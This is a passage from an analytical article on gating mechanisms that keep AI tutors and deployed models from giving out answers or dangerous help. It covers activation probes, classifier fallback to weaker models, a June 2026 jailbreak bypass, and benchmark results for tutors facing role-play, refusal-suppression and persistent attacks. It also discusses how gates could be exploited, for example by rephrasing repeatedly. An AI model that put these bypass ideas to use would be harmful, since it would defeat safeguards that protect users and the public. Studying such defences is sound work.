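SafeSwitch and conditional activation steering use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe, which is a simple classifier, reads these numbers and determines whether to change the model's behaviour. In a basic version, let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $w$ the probe's weights, $\theta$ a threshold, $v$ a direction that makes refusal more likely and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. The software replaces $h$ with

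$$h' = h + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[w \cdot h > \theta]\, v.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the probe's score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the model runs as usual. When it is 1, the software pushes the activations towards refusal before the model computes the next token.

For tutoring, *PIVOT* (2026) supplies part of this mechanism. It learns vectors for different teaching moves from cases where the model confuses one move with another. An operator can switch the vectors on, scale them or combine them without changing the model's weights. The vectors correspond to $v$ in the formula, but something else has to determine when to use them.

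It's debatable whether an in-model gate is separate from the writing of the reply, since one network does the computation for both. An operator can at least read the gate's score and override it. But the score depends on the student's whole message, so text that makes the model more willing to answer might also lower the score that should have stopped it. The probe also can't detect whether the second student has mastered projection unless her record is in the context and affects the activations. A tutor would be safer if code checked the record, as in SHAPE, and that result, instead of the probe, turned a teaching vector on or off.

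### Keeping the solution from the tutor

A tutor can't copy out a solution it never received, but many tutors do receive the solution. MWPTutor and StratL use it to follow the student's progress, and the tutors that Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested also had it.

Shi, Liang and Xu (2025) took the opposite approach in *EducationQ*, a framework for testing how well language models teach. A simulated student first answers a multiple-choice question. The teacher model then sees the question, the student's answer and reasoning, and whether the answer was correct, but never the options. The student keeps the options but can find out whether the first answer was right only from the teacher. After five rounds of conversation, the student retakes the test.

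A teacher that can't see the options can still be useful. With Llama 3.1 70B as both teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. But the experiment didn't include a teacher that could see the options, so it doesn't show what the restriction prevented or whether it made the teaching worse.

The restriction is also weaker than it looks. If the student's first answer was correct, the teacher has the answer and confirmation that it is right. Otherwise, the teacher may be able to solve the question itself. In the projection problem, hiding ½*b* from a capable model achieves very little, because the model can calculate it from the question. Withholding works better for information a model can't derive, such as a teacher's private marking notes or the hidden tests for a programming exercise.

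The restriction in EducationQ is permanent, so there is no decision and, strictly speaking, no gate. It becomes part of a gated system if the software passes the solution only to the solving branch. But a teaching branch without the solution has to work out for itself whether the student's steps are right, and a weak model may teach her a mistake.

The table also includes the safety classifiers with fallback that developers use in general-purpose models.

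| Design | What the gate reads | Who or what decides | What the decision controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAPE, by Zhao and colleagues | Required concepts and mastery state | Code, using a model's list of concepts | Which branch writes the reply |
| MWPTutor, by Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | Current step, help so far, student's answer | Code; in the live version a model also judges answers | Next move and which results it may state |
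| StratL, by Puech and colleagues | Conversation and previous intents | Hand-drawn graph, using a model's labels | Intents in the tutor's prompt |
| ScaffoldLM, by Li and colleagues | Solution steps and assessments of the student | Model that writes a plan | Sequence of teaching steps |
| Multi-agent tutor, by Zhao, Knežević and Käser | Draft reply | Judge model | Whether another model rewrites the draft |
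| Release control, by Kadir | Draft, permissions and, in the strict setting, conversation | Code, plus a model in the strict setting | Draft or fixed reply |
| Refusal tokens | Whole context | The model's first token, with an optional threshold | Answer or refusal |
| MoGU | Internal activations | Small learned component | Mix of willing and unwilling responders |
| SafeSwitch, conditional activation steering | Internal activations | Probe | Whether to change the model's behaviour |
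| Information limit, as in Shi and colleagues | Nothing during the lesson | Developer, in advance | What the teaching model can see |
| Safety classifier with fallback | Request or reply | Smaller model | Whether a less capable model answers |

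## How do deployed general-purpose models use gates?

A general-purpose model usually has no mastery state, so its gate has to assess the request itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this with safety classifiers, smaller models that detect requests and replies in restricted categories. If a classifier flags a request to one of the stronger Claude models, the system either blocks the request or re-runs it on a less capable model. Anthropic calls this re-run a fallback.

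### What the classifiers check

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with this kind of gate on June 9, 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the gate's classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent Fable 5 from responding. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic also offered the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5 and with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

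Other Claude models now have similar classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results, memory and content from connected services. Moving a request into an attachment therefore doesn't hide it from the gate. But someone who asks for a summary of a long security report can trigger a fallback because of a page they haven't read.

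This gate is much more exposed to the user's wording than the one in SHAPE because the model that makes the decision directly receives the text that might contain an attack. In SHAPE, the code that selects the branch handles only lists of concept names.

The next step depends on the category and the model the user chose. The table combines the Opus rules with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

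| Category | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Re-run on Opus 4.8 | Re-run on Opus 4.8 | Re-run on Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and molecular design | Re-run on Opus 5 | Re-run on Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Re-run on an Opus model | Re-run on Opus 5 | No fallback |
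| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Fallback in the help article; none recommended in the newer developer documentation | Blocked | Blocked |

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the same destinations for cybersecurity and biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The third row has changed since the first release. At launch, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 gave degraded responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. A deliberately degraded response is also a response mode, but the user may not realise that a gate was used. Anthropic now says these requests visibly fall back to another model.

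### What the user and the developer see

When a request in Anthropic's apps falls back to a less capable model, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can then edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

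When the classifier blocks a request in the app, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's API, the programming interface for developers, refuses the request by default, and another model answers only if the developer has asked for fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, with a field marking it as a refusal and usually another naming the category.

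A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or name up to three models, from those Anthropic permits, to try in order. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software listed Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now lists both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If evaluators ran a hacking test on Fable 5 with fallback enabled, they would partly be measuring Opus.

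The gate can also fire after the reply has begun. If the reply is being streamed (sent piece by piece as the model writes it), the text already sent to the developer stays in place and the fallback model continues from it. Otherwise, Anthropic drops the partial reply and the fallback model answers without seeing it.

The second approach looks safer, because Qi and colleagues found that a model given the start of a harmful reply is more likely to continue it. The effect may be small here, since the fallback model has its own safeguards and knows less that could be dangerous. But with the first approach, the user also keeps whatever the stronger model wrote before the classifier stopped it.

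After a fallback, the API stores for about an hour which model answered. Later requests in that conversation that allow fallback normally skip the stronger model and go straight to the fallback model. Anthropic does this to avoid attempts that would predictably fail. As a result, one flagged message can cause the fallback model to answer the harmless messages that follow.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that in a multi-agent system, only the agent whose request triggered the classifier moves to the fallback model. The others stay on Fable 5, so the system can end up running a mixture of models. They also distinguish a classifier block from a refusal by the main model. The main model can still refuse a request that passes the gate because of its safety tuning, so the gate supplements that training.

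Telling people when the gate has acted is fairer to honest users, but it also tells an attacker which attempts failed and in which category. Anthropic tries to make repeated attempts more expensive. At launch, Bricken and colleagues said that a request blocked before any output cost nothing. Anthropic now charges for such requests in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests.

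### Why a weaker model can be a response mode

A tutor that switches to a weaker model gains very little, because most models can work out that the projection is ½*b*. Switching models helps only when the harm depends on a capability that the weaker model lacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that Opus 5 can't assist a malicious user as much, even if it answers, because it has less biological capability than Fable 5.

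The argument becomes clearer with a simple calculation. Let $q$ be the probability that the gate flags a harmful request. Let $u_S$ be the average help an attacker gets from the stronger model when the gate misses the request, and $u_W$ the average help from the weaker one, with refusals counting as zero. With fallback, the attacker's expected help is

$$(1-q)\,u_S + q\,u_W.$$

With outright blocking, the second term disappears, which seems to make blocking safer. But Anthropic offers the weaker model to the public, and an attacker who meets a block can simply send it the same request. He then gets $u_W$ anyway. Compared with using only the weaker model, his expected gain is

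$$(1-q)(u_S - u_W)$$

under either policy. Fallback saves the attacker a few clicks, while an honest user gets a useful answer instead of a refusal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger model gives 10 units of help, the weaker one gives 2, and the gate flags 95% of harmful requests. The attacker can then expect 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4 units from one attempt, only 0.4 more than from the weaker model alone. If he can rephrase the request many times, his chance of getting past the gate at least once is much higher than 5%.

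The calculation also shows that if $u_W$ is itself dangerous, falling back to the weaker model only limits the additional harm. Anthropic therefore has to reconsider which model it falls back to as its models improve. At launch, it sent Fable 5's biology requests to Opus 4.8. It now sends them to Opus 5, which it considers less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers of its own. Opus 5 already needs a gate for offensive cybersecurity, which probably explains why those requests go to Opus 4.8.

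This argument applies less well to requests to extract a model's reasoning. The weaker model can't reveal the stronger model's reasoning, but it might reveal its own, which a competitor could also use for training. That may be why Anthropic blocks these requests on Opus instead of passing them to the weaker model.

### Checking who is asking

A virologist and an attacker can send the same message, as the two students did with the projection problem, and a classifier that reads only text has little to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore makes part of the decision outside the conversation. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes in cybersecurity and biology.

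Membership in such a programme has the same function as a mastery state. A user can't enrol herself just by writing that she works on vaccines. But someone has to verify the organisation first, and membership doesn't show that everyone there has good intentions.

Anthropic also says it is factoring in account trust signals to reduce wrongful blocks, but doesn't specify which signals. This could bring the gate closer to SHAPE, which combines what a request needs with what the person may have, although trust is harder to define than mastery of a concept such as the dot product.

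### From written rules to a classifier

A safety classifier needs many examples near the boundary between permitted and restricted requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers describe a way to produce them. They start with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and restrict. A language model then writes example requests and replies for each kind. The researchers expand this set by translating the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on it.

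The harmless training examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If the training data mentioned toxins only in weapons requests, the classifier might learn to flag the word "toxin". Adding questions about food poisoning and antivenom, labeled as permitted, can help it learn to distinguish weapons requests from harmless questions about toxins.

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other scored the reply as the model wrote it, so the system could stop a reply partway through. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals on a sample of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

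People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most of the restricted questions, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online as a public challenge. Its classifiers made attacks much harder, but one participant found a universal jailbreak within days.

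The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), addresses a weakness in judging inputs and outputs separately. A reply can look harmless without the question, for example if the user has asked the model to replace chemical names with code words. The new classifier evaluates the reply in the context of the whole conversation. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a lightweight probe on the main model's activations screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier.

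This arrangement used one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the conversation-reading classifier on everything. The researchers reported that it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Like the 2025 figures, these come from the company that sells the model.

Neither set of refusal figures indicates how often Fable 5 falls back, because the published systems targeted mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower area than Fable 5's gate, which covered almost all of biology at launch. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a session can contain many requests.

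Developers can change what a classifier blocks without starting over by rewriting its constitution, the rules it is trained to follow. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe benign uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The company reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Developers can read and debate the new rules, but a trained model still makes the final decision, and it may not have learned them exactly.

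Anthropic also checks conversations after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short instruction after each response, and the same model then assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This check isn't a gate, because the user already has the reply, but it can reveal misuse that the gate missed. Anthropic has also used the results to improve its other classifiers.

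### The June 2026 bypass

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of the model's gate in over 1,000 hours. In tests by an unnamed partner, the company said, the model did not comply with any harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. But Anthropic also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test.

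Three days later, on June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Because the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

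Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to general users on July 1.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The trade press article *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the 99% figure without independently measuring it. Anthropic also reports that outside researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

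Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it covers one technique that the developers already knew. Kadir's leak rules failed on attacks he hadn't written them for. A trained classifier should generalise better than a handful of text-matching rules, but its success against the attack it was trained to stop is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Fable 5. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and models from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

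When the new classifier blocks the technique on Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse. But if Anthropic is right, the user could still get the information from Opus 4.8, so the 99% block rate measures only how often Fable 5 is prevented from providing it.

This fits the fallback's purpose, which is to protect the difference in capability between the models. The episode suggests that the company and the government may not have agreed beforehand whether a breach should count when that difference was zero. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others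 can find them. By the company's account, the June bypass would score very low on the first.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its systems could redirect requests they judged to carry elevated cyber risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users doing legitimate security work could apply for trusted access. As at Anthropic, the decision depends on both the request and the person making it.

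In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before replying. The company said these models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. This gate selects the model that OpenAI expects to handle the conversation more carefully. A weaker model would offer no protection here, because a user in distress isn't trying to extract a dangerous capability.

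### Study modes

The same companies also sell tutoring, but their study modes leave the main decision to the student. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it said custom system instructions produced the teaching behaviour. It chose this approach so it could change the instructions quickly, and accepted some inconsistent behaviour across conversations. It said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

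The switch that turns on study mode fits the definition of a gate, but the student controls it and can turn the mode off during a conversation. Once the mode is on, a tutor that relies on system instructions is an ungated baseline.

Google's Guided Learning for Gemini and Anthropic's learning mode for Claude, both from 2025, also depend on the user choosing to learn. Google built Guided Learning on LearnLM, its work on training models to teach, so more of the teaching behaviour may come from the model's weights than it would with a prompt alone. Both companies presented their products as ways to guide students through questions, not as systems that check a record of mastery before releasing an answer.

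The difference probably reflects what the companies are trying to protect. A student who leaves study mode harms mainly her own learning, and she has a right to use the ordinary assistant. A school that wants to keep students in study mode would have to control the switch and would still need a tutor that keeps teaching when a student pushes for the answer.

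## How well did gated tutors hold when attacked?

With a gate, most general-purpose models became much harder to trick into leaking a solution, but some small models still leaked almost every time. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on SHAPE, each with and without the gate, using two main attacks. They wrote one text for each attack and attached it to every question. The refusal suppression text tells the model to answer directly and not to refuse or ask questions. The role play text tells the model that it is a different system whose only job is to output final answers.

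The table gives safety scores in percent. The "worst attack" columns show the lower of a model's scores under the two attacks.

| Model | No attack, ungated | No attack, gated | Worst attack, ungated | Worst attack, gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.82 | 91.55 | 24.23 | 92.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.86 | 93.66 | 66.27 | 89.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.05 | 92.25 | 4.28 | 77.46 |
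| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.59 | 93.66 | 6.41 | 39.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100.00 | 93.66 | 12.35 | 90.85 |
| GPT-5 | 91.21 | 89.44 | 74.35 | 85.92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.77 | 86.62 | 36.10 | 88.46 |
| GPT-5 nano | 93.35 | 77.46 | 31.12 | 73.94 |
| Qwen3-80B | 99.29 | 90.85 | 0.00 | 92.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.42 | 86.62 | 1.66 | 7.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.26 | 86.62 | 0.00 | 1.41 |

Qwen3-80B improved the most. Under refusal suppression, it leaked the solution every time without the gate but withheld it in 92.25% of cases with the gate. The gated model still gave the solution to every student who had mastered the concepts. Across all eleven models and both attacks, the lowest rate at which gated tutors helped such students was 98.28%, or one refusal in 58 cases.

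The two smaller Qwen3 models gained very little from the gate. With it, both withheld the solution 86.62% of the time when not attacked, but 15.49% or less under either attack. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models follow instructions too poorly for the method to work. The gated version of Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld the solution 92.25% of the time under refusal suppression, but only 39.44% under role play.

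The worst-case comparison also leaves out conditions in which the gate made models do worse. With no attack, nine of the eleven models leaked more often with the gate than without it. For some of them, this was a trade-off for no longer refusing students who had a right to the solution. That can't explain the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already gave the solution to 98.32% of those students without the gate. All three GPT-5 models also did worse with the gate under refusal suppression, and GPT-5 nano's drop from 90.02% to 73.94% is too large to be chance. A plausible reason is that the gate opens whenever the model listing the concepts leaves out the one the student lacks, while the ungated tutor has that missing concept written in its prompt.

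Whether this gate reduces leaks overall therefore depends on how often students attack. Suppose that, among the students whom the tutor should teach, a share $a$ use the role-play attack and the rest simply ask. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gate adds 73.18 percentage points of safety when students attack and costs 6.80 points when they don't. It reduces leaks overall if

$$73.18\,a > 6.80\,(1-a),$$

which means $a$ has to exceed about 8.5%. For GPT-5 nano the threshold is about 25%. All eleven models date from 2025, so current models could have quite different thresholds.

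### Other attacks, and false claims of mastery

Zhao and colleagues tried four more attacks on five of the models. Each cell gives safety in percent without the gate, then with it.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding the request | 90.14 → 100.00 | 89.44 → 93.66 | 97.89 → 92.96 | 92.96 → 93.66 | 100.00 → 94.37 |
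| Restricting the form of the reply | 6.34 → 94.37 | 83.10 → 91.55 | 90.14 → 92.96 | 90.14 → 92.96 | 99.30 → 89.44 |
| Dictating the opening words | 90.14 → 91.55 | 90.14 → 90.85 | 97.18 → 95.07 | 90.14 → 92.96 | 100.00 → 92.25 |
| Emotional pressure | 83.80 → 94.37 | 78.87 → 92.25 | 83.80 → 89.44 | 38.73 → 38.03 | 100.00 → 91.55 |

Most gated scores are above 90%, but the effect of an attack varies a lot between models. Restrictions on the reply, such as a ban on clarifying questions, barely affected ungated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but brought ungated Opus 4.5 down to 6.34%, well below the 24.23% in the first table, which covers only the two main attacks. Emotional pressure worked about equally well on Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the gate, although it was the weakest technique in the multi-turn tests by Zhao, Knežević and Käser. A developer can't safely assume that the worst attack on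 one model is also the worst on another.

A student can also claim to know the material. This worked much less well than role play against ungated tutors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety fell from 93.59% to 73.94%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

GPT-5 scored 91.55% when students made false claims, but the size of the effect is unclear because the paper gives two scores for GPT-5 with no attack: 100% in the comparison with false claims and 91.21% in the main results. The lower score is probably right. It fits the drop under attack that Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-5, and the 100% matches the model's helpfulness score, so it may have been copied from the wrong column. If 91.21% is right, the false claims made almost no difference to GPT-5.

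The researchers did not repeat this test on gated tutors. A gate that takes the mastery state from a separate record ought to do especially well on it. The nearest evidence is the role-play attack, which includes a claim to know all the concepts among many other things.

### Why the pedagogy score can fall while more students are taught

Under role play, Opus 4.5's pedagogy score fell from 82.35% without the gate to 68.70% with it, which looks as if the gate made the teaching worse. But the ungated tutor rarely withheld the solution, so its score covers only a few students. The share of all the students needing teaching who got it, which is safety times pedagogy, went up:

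$$0.2423 \times 0.8235 \approx 0.20 \quad\text{without the gate}, \qquad 0.9225 \times 0.6870 \approx 0.63 \quad\text{with it}.$$

The gate roughly tripled the number of students taught. The score fell because the extra replies that withheld the solution taught a missing concept less often than the few such replies from the ungated tutor. If those few would have taught a missing concept just as often with the gate, about 64% of the extra replies did so.

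The next table gives the same product for six models, in percent.

| Model | No attack, ungated | No attack, gated | Role play, ungated | Role play, gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74 | 67 | 20 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 85 | 66 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90 | 81 | 34 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 66 | 1 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 | 73 | 11 | 76 |
| Qwen3-80B | 70 | 60 | 0 | 69 |

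The gate increased the number of students each of these models taught under attack, but reduced it when there was no attack. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from teaching 80% of students to 66%, partly because it leaked the solution more often and partly because fewer of the replies that withheld the solution addressed a missing concept.

In Zhao and colleagues' scores, the share of cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a teaching reply rose from 11% to 76%. That is a gain of about 65 percentage points, or about seven times as many replies, though they describe it as a near 75% increase.

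### How precise the scores are

The printed percentages suggest that the researchers ran the ungated models three times and the gated ones once. If so, the three runs can't all have used the same 200 student–question pairs, because the number of ungated safety cases, 421, isn't divisible by three. Each run probably drew a new sample, in which case many of the ungated results come from pairs that the gated tutors weren't tested on.

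The draws also don't look uniform. About 20% of the pairs in the full benchmark describe a student who lacks nothing, so 600 random draws should include about 118 such pairs. The helpfulness scores imply 179, far more than chance would produce. The imbalance matters less because safety and helpfulness are each scored only on their own group of students.

For Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-80B, the worst-case score of 92.25% corresponds to 131 replies out of 142. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ cases, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

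$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat p = 131/142$ and $n = 142$, this interval runs from 86.7% to 95.6%. Most of the gains under attack are far larger than this uncertainty. The differences between the better gated models are not, so there is no good reason to prefer one that scored 92% to one that scored 89%. GPT-5's improvement is less certain than most. Its interval is about 79% to 91% with the gate and 70% to 78% without. Qwen3-8B's rise from 0% to 1.41% comes from two replies out of 142.

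One score, GPT-5 mini's 88.46% under refusal suppression, can't come from 142 cases. It would match 92 out of 104, so some results from that run may be missing.

These intervals account only for random variation in which pairs and replies were sampled, not for the choice of wording in each attack. A different role-play text might have changed the scores by more than that sampling variation.

### Students who keep asking

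Each student in SHAPE sends only one message. If students could each attack the gated Opus 4.5 tutor ten times, with the same independent chance of success each time, the tutor would hold out against only $0.9225^{10}$, or about 45%, of them. Attempts aren't independent, though, because attacks probably succeed more easily on some problems than on others. If students didn't learn from their failures, the figure would be between 45% and 92%.

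Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested persistence directly, though with a different kind of gate. On 240 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 60 from each of four difficulty levels, they compared a base tutor that had only a prompt with two others. These were the multi-agent tutor, whose judge checks each draft, and the reasoning tutor, which has no gate. Even the base tutor's prompt included a warning that the student would beg, mislead and pretend to be stuck.

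Measured leakage depended heavily on the strength of the simulated student. A Qwen2.5-7B model instructed to extract the answer often departed from its role and solved the problem itself. Against the base Qwen-32B tutor, it did so in 75% of dialogues and got the tutor to leak the answer in only 4%. Each dialogue ended once either side had revealed the answer, so many ended before the attack could succeed. A developer who tested with only this student would have thought the ungated tutor was nearly safe.

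The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model on simulated dialogues about 1,000 other problems, in which each student message used one of six attack techniques. This version rarely solved the problem itself, and it got the same tutor to leak in 70% of dialogues. The table gives the fine-tuned model's success rates in percent. The Qwen tutors are Qwen2.5 models, and Llama-8B is Llama 3.1.

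| Task and tutor model | Base tutor | Multi-agent tutor | Reasoning tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Llama-8B | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Maths, Qwen-7B | 82 | 61 | 38 |
| Maths, Qwen-32B | 70 | 4 | 3 |
| Maths, Qwen-72B | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-7B | 88 | 61 | 10 |
| Coding, Qwen-7B | 88 | no result reported | 41 |

In maths, both defences worked well on three of the four models. On Qwen-7B, the multi-agent tutor still leaked in most dialogues, but after about ten turns on average instead of six. For the main maths models, the results varied little across three runs, and all 36 comparisons between a defended tutor and the base tutor remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

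The attacker had trained only on maths, but it did just as well on multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health. It also succeeded on programming tasks, where a leak meant a complete program that passed the official tests. Zhao, Knežević and Käser describe tutors that began with guidance, moved on to pseudo-code and code fragments, then merged the fragments into a working solution. Because partial programs don't count as leaks, a student could get most of the code without a leak being recorded.

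The reasoning tutor did at least as well as the multi-agent one in every row where both appear, and far better on multiple choice. So adding a separate check doesn't necessarily work better than having the same model plan its reply first. The true gap may be wider, because leaks that the multi-agent tutor's own judge missed may not have been counted. The scoring judge agreed well with two human annotators, but the comparison covered only 30 tutor replies.

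Leak rates also measure only part of a tutor's job. No student in this study was entitled to the answer, so a tutor that refused to discuss the problem at all would have had a leak rate of zero. Zhao, Knežević and Käser left evaluating the quality of the hints to future work.

GPT-5 did much better than the open models. As a base tutor with no gate, it leaked the answer in 4.58% of dialogues with the fine-tuned attacker. In SHAPE, ungated GPT-5 leaked in about 26% of cases after a single role-play message. The two tests used different problems, attacks and prompts. In the first test, the tutor was told never to reveal the answer, while SHAPE's baseline prompt permits it for students who have mastered the material. This fits the idea that much of a gate's benefit comes from removing that permission before the model writes.

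### Newer tests and real students

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven ungated models on maths, physics and chemistry, using 3,135 single messages and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Its figures for giving away answers come from the single messages, where some of the most restrained models did so around 14% to 16% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B reached 37.9% in chemistry. The average rate of "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% in single messages to 77.8% in conversations, but this category covers over-trust in the tutor, loss of independence and emotional attachment, so the rise isn't evidence about leaks. Length doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the conversations used different questions, which the researchers had designed to escalate.

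An attack that gets past a gate doesn't always produce a leak. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) examines gates that screen a student's message for attempts to override the tutor's instructions. The researchers sent 171 attempts that had passed the screening to GPT-4.1 with a tutoring prompt. The model provider's own filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. The gate's bypass rate greatly overstated the danger here, but these attempts were also too weak to show what the gate would add against a capable attacker.

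*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* sets pass marks for how its C++ tutor handles both attackers and honest students. The tutor must not give a scripted attacker any solution that the detector confirms, and at least 95% of its replies under pressure must stay within the permitted level of help. The judge may send back no more than 5% of replies to students who are honestly stuck, and blocking even one such reply outright counts as a failure. The tutor could still pass the first test if it leaked a solution that the detector failed to recognise.

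None of these attackers were real students. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) analyses logs from a university Python course in autumn 2025, before the developers of the course's assistant, PeteChat, added guardrails. Students under assessment pressure probed for answers, and the assistant sometimes gave them. The paper has no student results from the later, guarded versions, so it can't show whether the guardrails held.

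How often students try to extract answers also varies between courses. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that 309 cybersecurity students sent an AI tutor 142,526 queries, of which only 3.5% asked for the solution. Kobler and colleagues found that extracting answers was the main use in the four courses they studied. If only 3.5% of messages were attacks, SHAPE's gate would make Gemini 2.5 Pro leak more often overall, because the gate reduces that model's leaks only when attacks exceed about 8.5% of messages. However, a student who finds an attack that works may well reuse it and share it with classmates.

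Neither SHAPE nor the multi-turn study tested an attacker who set out to exploit a known gate. SHAPE's attacks push the tutor to give an answer, but none is designed to make the model that lists the concepts leave one out, which would open the gate. The fine-tuned attacker came somewhat closer, because it was trained on dialogues with the reasoning tutor. But it learned by imitating attack messages, and Zhao, Knežević and Käser don't describe selecting the successful ones. Students who understood the gate could probably do better than these attackers, much as encoded answers got past Kadir's text-matching rules.

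## Why do gated systems still give way?

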